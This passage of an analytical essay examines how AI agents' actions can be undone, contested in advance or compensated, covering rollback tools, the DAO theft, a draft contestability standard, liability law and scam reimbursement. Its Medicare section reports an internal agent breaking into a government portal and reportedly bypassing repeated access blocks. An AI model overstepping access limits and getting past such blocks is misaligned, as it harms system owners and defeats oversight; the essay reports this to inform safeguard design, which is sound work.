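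Planarian also handles changes to outside databases. It saves the old values of any rows before the agent changes them, and afterward it records which rows the agent added. To undo the change, it restores the old values and deletes the added rows. On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the completion time. Planarian assumes that nobody else touches the same data, which wouldn't be true in a shared booking system. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes, the method also works only if a compensating step exists and succeeds.

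### Delays enforced by a ledger

A blockchain can enforce a delay that the agent and its principal can't skip. A timelock is a program on the chain that publishes an order and carries it out only after a set time. Some lending services on Ethereum use timelocks of a few days for changes to their rules, so that users who dislike a change can withdraw their money first. But the order still runs when the time is up, even if many people object, unless the program also lets someone cancel it.

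Transactions on an optimistic rollup can be challenged for a week after they happen. Anyone moving money back to Ethereum has to wait until that week is over. Users in a hurry can pay a dealer to give them the money immediately and wait in their place. The dealer can redo the calculation, so it knows whether a challenge would succeed.

Such a challenge can show only that the result doesn't follow from the rules. If an agent with valid credentials pays the wrong person, the calculation is still correct, so the sender can't use the challenge window to get the money back. In 2016, the Ethereum community had to decide what to do about a much larger transfer that the software had allowed.

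### The DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. Investors had put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million. An investor who disagreed with the others could split off and move her share to a new "child" fund. On June 17, 2016, someone exploited a mistake in this feature. The program paid out a share before recording the payment, so the attacker could claim the same share repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a child fund.

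The rules required ether to stay in a new child fund for at least 27 days, and then through a voting period, before anyone could withdraw it. The delay was meant to let other investors join the new fund, but it also stopped the attacker from spending the money right away. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Developers first proposed blocking the stolen ether, then dropped the plan because it would have left the network open to attack. On July 20, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it.

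Supporters of the reversal considered the attack an obvious theft, made possible by a programming mistake that no investor had agreed to. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% of the ether counted was in favor, though holders of only a small share of all ether took part. Opponents pointed out that the fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so the attacker had arguably done only what the terms allowed. They also feared that if a majority could rewrite the ledger once, nobody could rely on a transaction being final. Some of them continued the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether.

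The delay helped because the theft was public and large enough for thousands of people to act. Someone who loses $500 to an agent's mistaken payment can't expect a network to change its software for her. She needs a person who already has the power to cancel the payment, and rules for when to use that power. The DAO had neither, so the community had to argue about who could reverse the theft while the delay was running out.

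### Recovery in tests and in real use

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop and made 30% of the tool calls fail. The agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, close to the 60% it managed in a small trial without failures. Most other methods fell to between 0 and 7%. Returning to a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, but this is the method that allowed 200 unwanted emails to be sent. Atomix added less than a hundred-thousandth of a second to each step.

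Reports from users are much less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public evidence on 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 described a failure, and the rest were unclear. Rollback succeeded fully in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint in 1 of 27. Logs led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed completely, because users could work out from them what had happened and repair it.

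These figures aren't failure rates, since people mostly write reports when something breaks. AI models also did the initial labeling, though Hapuarachchi checked the final labels. The individual cases still show how undo can fail. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes too. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

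None of the 38 systems in practical use offered a way to compensate for what an agent had done in outside systems. Research prototypes did, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using one in real work. The systems in practical use therefore mostly protect the user's own files, although a payment, booking or message is more likely to affect outsiders.

### What a deployer would have to prove

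Planarian rejects any change to an outside system that it can't undo. This would be too strict as a general legal requirement, because an agent could never send an email. A more practical rule would let an agent act immediately only if the action stays reversible for a stated period, and would require a holding period for all other actions. The deployer (the organization using the agent) would need more than the existence of an undo command to show that an action stays reversible.

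| What the deployer has to show | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Every route to the action includes the safeguard | Try the action directly with each credential the agent can reach |
| Recovery restores everything the action changed | Act on a copy, undo it and compare the result with the original |
| Undoing the action spares other people's later work | Have someone else edit the data before the undo |
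| Recovery doesn't repeat payments or messages | Interrupt the agent just after it sends one, then restart it |
| The period is long enough for people to notice a mistake | Compare it with how long past objections took to arrive |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating such interruptions, since one successful restart doesn't show that later ones will work. It also recommends running the test on an unprotected version that should produce duplicates. If none appear, the test probably couldn't have detected them in the real system either. Recovery time should run until the service works again, not just until the program restarts. At PocketOS, the outage lasted far longer than the restoration.

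The length of the recovery window matters as much as how well the undo works. In the earlier model, more than a third of valid objections would arrive after a 48-hour window had closed.

### Where reversibility runs out

A deployer can't meet such a requirement for a disclosure, so the only protection there is a delay beforehand.

Reversal can also hurt people who relied on the action. Suppose an airline's agent sells a ticket at a mistaken price, and the buyer then books a nonrefundable hotel. Canceling the ticket undoes the airline's mistake but leaves the buyer with a hotel booking she can't use. She may have as much reason to contest the cancellation as the airline had to contest the sale, so she should hear about the cancellation before it happens.

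Storage is usually a smaller problem. Suppose a company has 10 terabytes of data and changes 2% of it each day. Thirty daily full copies would take up 300 terabytes, but saving only the changes would take about 6. Simple tasks need far less. In *DART* (2026), snapshots for navigation and for filling in a schedule form took up no more than about 15 kilobytes. Video needs much more space, as does keeping every version for years.

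Privacy law can require a deletion to be permanent. In certain circumstances, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay. A company that keeps every deleted record in case someone wants it back may violate that right. Data can also remain in places other than backups. *Always-On Agents* describes deletion requests that take effect in only some of the places where an agent keeps information, so a summary in the agent's memory might remain after the original record is deleted.

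As with the flight, the irreversible step should come last, because erasing one thing can also destroy another that someone still needs. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' test tasks, an agent must remove leaked passwords from a software project's entire history and recover work that teammates lost when someone deleted their branches, which are separate lines of work. Git still holds the lost work, but the cleanup that removes the passwords also removes anything that no longer belongs to a branch. The agent therefore has to put the lost work back on a branch before removing the passwords, or it will destroy that work for good.

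An erasure request can also be a reason for a short hold. An agent might confuse the requester with another customer of the same name, as agents did in the simulated shop, and erase the wrong records. The company could hide the records immediately, tell the account holder, and erase the data a week later. The regulation generally gives a company up to a month to tell the person what it has done about a request, so a week's delay to catch such mistakes seems defensible, but keeping the data indefinitely would not be.

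## How could an outsider object before an agent acts?

A week's delay before an erasure protects the account holder only if she hears about the erasure in time and somebody can stop it when she objects. To contest an agent's action in advance, an outsider needs six things.

| What the affected party needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Notice she can use | She hears about the action afterward, or gets a message she can't interpret |
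| Reasons | She can't tell which mistake to correct |
| Standing, meaning the right to bring a challenge | The reviewer turns her away because she isn't a customer |
| A forum, meaning a person or body that hears challenges | Her complaint sits in an inbox nobody reads |
| Time | The deadline passes while she is looking for evidence |
| Power to stop the act | The reviewer agrees with her after the files are gone |

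*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends several of these, including short letters of reasons in plain language and an impartial review with published timelines.

Research on controlling agents often focuses on the principal, the person who delegates to the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how a system should decide whether an agent may use a tool. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge by that person afterward. This doesn't cover an outsider, who has delegated nothing.

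### A draft standard

*Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes that a permission should have a route for objections attached before an agent uses it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that people circulate when they hope to create an internet standard. Pinto, an independent researcher, submitted it as an individual in August 2026. It expires in March 2027, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, has not endorsed it.

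In Pinto's example, a platform permits an agent to suspend the account of a user, Alice. The platform can use its records to prove that it authorized the suspension, but Alice may not be able to learn from them where she can contest it, who may file a challenge, how long she has, or whether a challenge would stop anything. Suppose the platform instead plans to delete her account permanently, along with the only recordings of her old band.

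The platform would first write down the terms for contesting the deletion, including the forum, who may file and how, the procedure, the deadline and the effect of a filing. Software then computes a digest of the signed terms, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The platform includes the digest in its signed permission for this one deletion. If it later switches to a more favorable forum or shortens the deadline, the terms no longer match the digest. The platform could still write the terms after the deletion and backdate them, so Pinto wants the system that carries out the deletion to sign a record that it checked the terms beforehand.

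Naming a forum doesn't mean the forum has agreed to take the case. The forum could sign a separate agreement to hear disputes about each deletion, but this would slow down every action and might reveal confidential details. It can instead publish one signed statement that accepts a whole class of cases. The statement has to define the class by exact technical rules, because two programs might produce different results when checking whether a phrase such as "unfair deletions" covers Alice.

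The forum can use this statement to protect people like Alice. In Pinto's sample, the forum accepts only cases that allow at least 30 days for filing, so a platform that wanted to give Alice only two days to file would have to find another forum.

The filing period starts with an event that has its own authenticated record, because the platform could misstate when it sent the notice. The event can be the publication of an entry in a public log, the delivery of the notice, or the action itself, unless the objection is meant to stop that action beforehand. If Alice's notice arrives on September 3 and she has 30 days, she can file until October 3. If nobody can prove delivery, the software has to report the deadline as unknown rather than assume a date.

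Many owners of dormant accounts no longer use the address the platform has for them, so some notices will never reach them. If delivery fails, Pinto allows a second event to start the objection period, provided that the terms specify this in advance. The platform could, for example, publish an entry in a register. Without this fallback, it might never be able to delete the account of someone who has died.

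The notice Pinto specifies identifies the deletion and the terms but doesn't have to give the platform's reason for the deletion. A notice with only digests and a web address would meet the technical minimum, but Alice wouldn't know what to dispute. If she learned that the reason was two years without a login, she could reply that she has been ill and still wants the account.

Alice files her objection on September 20. If the forum accepts it, the forum signs a receipt that identifies this exact deletion, and the receipt triggers the effect specified in the terms. Acceptance doesn't mean she is right or entitled to a remedy. This process works like a court rule that a challenge suspends a deportation, except that the forum has to accept the filing first. If the forum takes two days to accept a filing, an objection on the last day may come too late unless the terms include a grace period.

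### Holding an action or fencing it

The terms can give an accepted filing one of three effects.

| Effect | When the filing has to be in place | What happens to Alice's account |
|---|---|---|
| "none" | Before the filing deadline | The platform can delete it while the forum considers her case |
| "hold_before_execution" | Before the deletion runs | It stays as it is, and the deletion waits |
| "fence_after_execution" | After the platform takes it offline but before it erases the data | It stays offline, and the erasure waits |

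A fence makes sense when an action is executed some time before it becomes final. Suppose the platform takes Alice's account offline on September 1 and plans to erase the data on October 3. If the forum accepts her objection on September 20, the fence stops the erasure. Alice still can't log in, and people who follow links to her recordings find nothing. Putting the account back online would require a separate decision, which remains possible because the platform hasn't destroyed the data.

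If an action becomes final as soon as it executes, as a disclosure does, a fence has nothing left to stop and only a hold could help. A fence is better when waiting is dangerous, for example if someone has taken over Alice's account and is using it to spread malware. Pinto recommends a fence or no automatic effect where holds would create unacceptable risks, since a filing that takes little effort could otherwise block an urgent action.

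A hold takes effect only if the forum accepts a filing before the deletion runs. A platform could send the notice at noon and delete the account a minute later, following these rules without giving Alice any real chance to object. The platform therefore also needs to wait for a set period before deleting the account. Using a fixed date for this is risky because the notice may arrive late. If the permission takes effect on October 3 but the notice doesn't arrive until September 30, Alice has only three days. The platform could avoid this by allowing the deletion only after her filing period ends.

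The system that carries out the deletion also has to accept the hold or fence and be able to enforce it. Pinto requires a separate signed commitment from whoever controls that step, and receiving a message about the objection isn't enough. If PocketOS had promised its customers a hold, the promise would have done little to protect them unless Railway, whose system ran the delete command, had also committed to it.

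An objection and a delete command can arrive almost simultaneously. Clocks on different machines may not match, so signed timestamps don't reliably show which came first. The system that controls the account could solve this by numbering the events in order and refusing the deletion if an accepted objection has a lower number.

### A way in that doesn't depend on the account

If Alice has to log in to read the notice or file an objection, she can't contest the deletion of her account once it has happened. Pinto therefore requires at least one route that doesn't rely solely on the login the action would disable. The platform could send her a separate access code, let her prove her identity another way, or provide a public lookup that protects her privacy.

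Alice may lose access to her account even before the deletion, because the platform has locked it or she has forgotten her password after two years. If the platform also provides her email, the notice may be in an inbox she can't open. In Michigan, people accused of benefit fraud said the state had sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer checked.

The evidence Alice needs to support her objection may also be inside the account. For example, old messages might show that the band lost its other copies of the recordings. While the account is offline, she should still be able to download those messages, or the forum should be able to see them.

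A process that lets outsiders object needs protection from criminals. A fake notice could send Alice to a website that steals her password, and someone who intercepted her access code could impersonate her. Alice should therefore be able to check a genuine notice independently, for example by going to the forum's known website instead of following a link.

### The Medicare portal breach

In 2026, the Australian government learned about an agent's action only months after it happened. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. According to the article, OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

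The agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The harm seems to have been limited, since the portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

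OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and said it should have handled its response better.

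A short deadline to object can expire unnoticed, even if it starts when the notice is delivered. If the email had announced a pending action and given the agency 24 hours to object, the deadline would have passed before anyone read the email, even if a delivery receipt showed that it arrived on Thursday. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security center, but it still took until the following Tuesday to confirm the weakness that OpenAI had described. A person with no security staff could need much longer. Pinto distinguishes issuing a notice from delivering it, and accepts neither as proof that anyone has read it.

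Earlier disclosure would have let the agency close the hole sooner, but it couldn't have prevented the breach. OpenAI had not planned the intrusion, so it had no reason to give notice beforehand and had given no permission to which it could attach terms. Pinto's design covers only actions somebody has authorized.

The agent had, however, encountered something close to an advance objection. It reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page. A website's owner can use a block to refuse an action without knowing which agent will attempt it. A developer could design its software to stop the agent after a block until a person decides whether it may continue. This wouldn't help someone like Alice, who has no website to protect.

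### Fairness, standing and remedy

Even if the platform follows every step of Pinto's design, Alice could still face a biased forum. The software reports whether the platform chose the forum alone, whether several parties signed the choice, or whether an outside authority made it. It never reports that a forum is independent, because signatures can't prove that. If the platform controls three organizations and all of them sign, they don't count as several parties. Even a forum that an outside authority chose might depend on the platform for income.

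*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* discusses a related limit of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. Such a body can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify the company having so much power in the first place. That may be a secondary concern for Alice, because a platform-funded forum that can save her recordings is more useful to her than an independent one that can't.

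The platform's terms also determine who has standing. They might limit it to account holders, which would exclude the other members of Alice's band, or to paying customers, which could exclude Alice herself. Recording the rule in advance prevents the platform from changing it after she complains, but doesn't fix a bad rule. The forum agrees to the rule on standing when it accepts a class of cases, so it could refuse to take part if the rule is too narrow.

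A hold or fence gives someone time to decide the dispute, but Pinto leaves the decision to other procedures. The forum might let the platform delete the account, order it to keep the recordings, or require it to give Alice a copy before deletion. Two other Internet-Drafts, the *Agentic Dispute Protocol* and *ADRP*, cover matters such as evidence, rulings and remedies. The platform and the forum would also need a deadline for the ruling, or an unfounded objection could block a legitimate deletion for months.

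The parts of the design that would stop an action are the least tested. Pinto wrote a working program for a basic version. An AI-assisted reconstruction from the written specification matched its results after he fixed some ambiguities. But in the basic version, the filing period starts when the action takes place, and a filing has no automatic effect. The tests show that software can verify the terms consistently, but they don't show that a hold or fence works in practice. Pinto reports no outside review or use in a live service.

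### People nobody can identify, and too many notices

The platform's records show that the account belongs to Alice, and they may show who she shared folders with. They probably don't include the drummer who gave her the recordings years ago and kept no copy. Nobody can send him a notice, although he has as much to lose as she does.

Notifying everyone the platform can identify would generate too many notices. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible actions. At that rate, a company whose agents make a million calls a day would take about 8,000 such actions. If each affected three outsiders, the company would have to send 24,000 notices a day. People who deal with many such companies would soon stop reading the notices, just as users who see many approval prompts tend to refuse fewer dangerous commands.

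A company could reduce the number of notices by sending individual ones only when the possible loss is both permanent and serious. It could also combine them, so that someone who shares 12 folders with accounts that are being closed gets only one message. The message should start with what the recipient will lose, since they may not recognize the name of the account or the agent.

A public register could reach some people the company can't identify. Marriage and merger notices work this way, and Pinto lists publication as one way to make the terms available. The platform would list each planned deletion, and the drummer could search the list and object. But he would have to know that the register exists and check it at the right time. An alert service could help if he knew what to search for.

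The register might also expose Alice. If the platform belonged to an addiction clinic, an entry with her name would reveal that she had been a patient. Replacing her email address with a digest wouldn't be enough, because anyone who knew or guessed the address could compute the same digest and look for a match. Pinto recommends lookup codes that nobody can guess. But the drummer wouldn't have the code, and an entry vague enough to protect Alice might be too vague for him to recognize. For sensitive accounts, the company may have to stop trying to reach unknown people and rely on keeping a recoverable copy for longer.

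The AI Incident Database lets people look up incidents, including the Medicare breach, by the organization harmed. People can use it to learn from an incident but not to stop it. A register for objections would have to list pending actions, and only the companies planning them could supply that information.

A representative could read such a register on behalf of people who don't have time to. The terms could give standing to a consumer group, a trade union or a public ombudsman, who could then object for people whom the company hasn't identified. The representative could check a random sample instead of every entry. Suppose a platform plans 10,000 deletions and 2% of them are mistakes. A random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are mistakes, the chance falls to about 10%.

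The representative also has to recognize the mistake. She could easily discover that the agent had counted paying customers as dormant, which could justify a hold on the whole batch, but she couldn't tell from the platform's records that Alice's recordings were the only copies.

Representatives and automated tools could also overwhelm the forum with objections. An AI agent that reads notices for Alice could help her keep up with them, but if everyone had one, filing an objection would take almost no effort. Pinto allows limits on filings, such as deposits or caps on how many one party can submit, but the platform has to set them before the action and could not introduce a cap after a consumer group had started to object. A cap on the group's filings should also leave Alice free to file her own, because the group may decide that one band's recordings aren't worth one of its objections.

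## Can compensation take the place of reversal?

If nobody objects in time, the platform deletes Alice's recordings and she can only ask for redress. Suppose it offers her $500, a price at which she might never have sold them. It then matters whether the platform had the right to delete the recordings as long as it paid her.

### Consent or a price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect what someone is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must get the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by a court or another public body, even if the owner would have asked for more. If the law makes something inalienable, such as a person's freedom, she can't sell it even if she wants to.

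Requiring consent can block changes that would benefit everyone. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and the townspeople value the park at $10 million. If enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the total price exceeds $10 million and the town doesn't get the park. A company that wants to close an old storage system would have a similar problem if each of its 1,000 customers had a veto.

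A liability rule avoids this but may pay people too little. An owner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him could be bluffing or attached to it, and a neighbor's sale at $10,000 doesn't show which. Alice's recordings might have no market price.

Calabresi and Melamed ask why the law doesn't simply charge a thief the value of what he took. A thief's willingness to pay an estimated price doesn't show that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner. He also knew what he was going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. A driver can't negotiate with everyone he might injure, so the law generally lets him drive and makes him pay for accidents.

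The platform is closer to the thief's position when it deletes Alice's account, because it knows whose account it is and could ask her. It couldn't have asked the drummer, whose only copy was in her account. Compensation is therefore easier to justify as a substitute for the drummer's consent than for Alice's. A right to object before the deletion gives Alice less protection than a property rule would, because the forum can overrule her and the platform can treat her silence as permission.

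### When courts decide that money is not enough

American courts consider a similar question when someone asks for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a company that had won a patent case could get an injunction only by showing that it had suffered an irreparable injury and that remedies such as damages were inadequate. The company also had to show that an injunction would be fair to both sides and wouldn't harm the public interest.

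The test for an injunction before trial comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008, reproduced by Justia). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. A lower court imposed several restrictions, including that the Navy turn off its sonar whenever it detected a marine mammal within 2,200 yards. The appeals court upheld the order, reasoning that a plaintiff with a strong case need only show a possibility of irreparable harm.

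The Supreme Court required irreparable harm to be likely. It lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged because the need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the animals and to the people who study and watch them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, favoring a sliding scale on which a plaintiff with a very strong case could get an injunction with weaker evidence of harm.

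If Alice learned of the deletion in time, she could probably show that irreparable harm was likely, because she would lose the only copies. A consumer group challenging the agent's general permission to delete accounts would have a harder time showing this. If 2% of deletions are mistakes, the group could predict that some customers would be harmed, but harm to any particular customer would be unlikely. A short automatic hold can be worthwhile even when the risk is that low, because it costs much less than a lawsuit and doesn't require a judge to act within hours.

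The Court also noted that the Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years, so this wasn't a new activity with completely unknown effects. A company that has just connected its agent to a new payment tool couldn't make that argument.

### Why the threat of paying may not be enough

Having to pay for harm afterward can also help prevent it by giving people a reason to be careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies reasons this may work badly: the party that causes the harm may be unable to pay for it, may never face a lawsuit, or may know less about the risk than a regulator. The paper also considers the administrative costs of liability and regulation.

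Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses the first two problems mathematically. Let *x* be what a party spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm it would do. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if the party has assets of *y* and victims sue with probability *q*, the party will minimize

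*x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*).

Suppose a startup's agent has a 2% chance per year of destroying customer data worth $1 million. A safeguard costing $3,000 a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $10,000. But the startup has only $400,000, and there is a 50% chance that its customers would sue over the loss. The safeguard therefore reduces the startup's expected payments by only 0.01 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $2,000, so the startup has no financial reason to buy it. With only one of these problems, the safeguard would still be worth buying, since it would save the startup $4,000 if customers always sued or $5,000 if the startup could pay in full.

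The three problems affect an agent's developer, deployer and user differently.

| | Ability to pay | Chance of a lawsuit | Knowledge of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often high, but one flaw could harm customers of thousands of deployers | Lower if victims can't tell whether the model or the deployer's setup was at fault | Sees failures at many deployers, but not which files have no backup |
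| Deployer | Varies, and may be low for a startup | Highest where victims are its own customers | Knows its data and permissions, but may never have seen a serious failure |
| User | Usually low | Low if the loss is small or the user is hard to trace | Knows the instructions, but often little about how the agent can fail |

A regulator that collected incident reports from every company could know more about how often agents fail than any single company does. If companies underestimate the risk, they will take even less care than the model predicts from lawsuits and assets alone.

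But Shavell's regulator can't observe each party's circumstances, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others. He finds that combining regulation with liability is usually best, and that the standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone. For example, a regulator could require a 48-hour recovery period for deletions, and the threat of lawsuits could lead a company that stores medical records to provide a longer one. But if that company had almost no money to pay damages or would almost never be sued, liability would give it no reason to exceed the standard.

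### British scam victims

Since October 7, 2024, Britain has required firms to reimburse scam victims for bank transfers that arrive almost immediately and that the sender usually can't call back. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. A firm can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was not careful enough.

PSR (2026), the country's payments regulator, reports that victims received £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. That averages about £1,000 for each of the roughly 301,500 claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35.

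The protection looks weaker when the figures include losses outside the scheme, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or to another account in the victim's name. On that measure, Frontier Economics found that reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The rate ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, though part of this variation comes from differences in how they recorded claims.

The regulator found no sign that compensation made customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most had no reason to behave differently.

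Frontier Economics valued the 21% fall in scams at £73 million a year, while preventing fraud and handling claims cost firms an extra £44 to £56 million. The net benefit of £17 to £29 million is uncertain, because other things also affect fraud.

The scheme suits these losses because the victim lost money and the bank's records show how much. Like the power to delay payments, it doesn't cover an AI agent's own mistakes, because it applies only when someone has deceived a consumer. It is unclear whether a consumer qualifies if a forged invoice deceives only her agent.

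### Dutch childcare benefits

It has been much harder to compensate Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly treated as having misused childcare benefits. The authority demanded large repayments, often over minor errors, and drove many families into debt. It had used software to score applications for risk, but officials and harsh rules also played a large part.

Parents recognized as victims receive at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, and victims had received €40,400 on average, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The total cost by then, including debt relief, support for children and administration, was about €6.9 billion, according to answers published by the parliament's upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

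Parents whose losses were larger than the €30,000 payments can claim more, and the government aims to finish handling these claims by the end of 2027, about seven years after it announced the payments. In September 2026, one of the organizations handling the claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete 675 to meet the target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents there were waiting 180 days before anyone took up their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

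The standard payment was meant to help quickly, but it also reached people who hadn't been victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million. The ministry isn't asking for the money back, but these cases slowed down help for the real victims. Checking every claim more strictly at the start would also have delayed that help.

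Money can pay off the affected parents' debts, but it can't restore the years that some of them lost with children who were taken into care. It is often disputed how far the benefit debts contributed to these removals. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to have the files of all such removals reviewed, but for now this isn't happening.

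The children of affected parents may also have claims. According to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent in a ruling published on November 25, 2026. A compensation scheme for customers whose records an agent destroys could similarly overlook other people who depended on those records.

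### Europe's new product liability rules

Someone harmed by an AI agent in the European Union may soon have a claim against the agent's manufacturer, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, and it expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or first used commercially after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier.

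Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What a defective agent did | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| Deleted someone's family photographs | Yes, for financial loss, and for emotional loss where national law allows it |
| Deleted a company's customer database | No, because the data was for professional use |
| Sent a private message to a stranger | Not for the disclosure alone, but possibly for a resulting psychological injury that doctors recognize |
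| Paid the wrong person | Not for the lost money alone |

PocketOS therefore couldn't have used these rules to claim for its database. Alice might be able to claim for her recordings, but she may receive very little if replacing the storage costs almost nothing and her country's law doesn't compensate for the emotional loss.

Alice would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.

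Even after disclosure, the technology may be too complex for the claimant to prove a defect. The court must then presume one if she shows that a defect is likely, and it can do the same for the causal link. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It generally can't blame a defect on a later software update if it controlled the update, and it can't use its contract to limit what it owes the injured person. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim normally has three years to sue after she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue generally expires after ten years.

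If the platform built the agent for its own use, the platform can count as the manufacturer, but Alice's claim would still require a defect. An agent that deletes the accounts the platform told it to delete may be working properly. In that case, her complaint is about the platform's decision, and she would have to rely on her contract, data-protection law or national rules on negligence.

In 2022 the European Commission separately proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made some negligence claims easier to prove. It would have given claimants better access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims over AI still depend mainly on each country's law.

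### What insurers leave out

Insurance can pay for harm when the company responsible can't. But a company with few assets has less reason to buy it, because part of the premium would cover harm that the company could never have paid for itself. Some laws therefore require drivers and certain businesses to have insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) notes that such requirements also help victims collect what courts award them.

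Some insurers, however, are moving to exclude AI-related claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance forms. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies such as directors' and professional liability. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, and a few sell policies specifically for AI failures, so a company has to check its own policy.

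A general liability policy without an AI exclusion might still not cover a deleted database, because standard American policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property. Cyber insurance may pay to restore data, but only if the data can be restored.

An insurance exclusion could make a wealthy company more careful, since it would have to pay claims itself. If the company has few assets, the exclusion mainly reduces what victims can collect. A rule that let agents act immediately as long as deployers pay for mistakes would therefore need to require insurance that covers the agent's actions.

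### Paying instead of waiting

The best argument for compensation is that, unlike a hold, it doesn't delay useful actions. It can also help people who never received a notice or didn't understand it. If a company can refund a wrong charge with interest the same day, a right to object beforehand would add little.

Compensation works less well when the company can treat it as a fee for doing what it wants. Suppose a platform saves $20,000 by deleting 10,000 dormant accounts, and 200 of the deletions are mistakes that cost the owners $500 each. If all 200 owners claimed compensation for their losses, the platform would have to pay $100,000, but if only 20 of them claim, it pays $10,000 and still comes out ahead.

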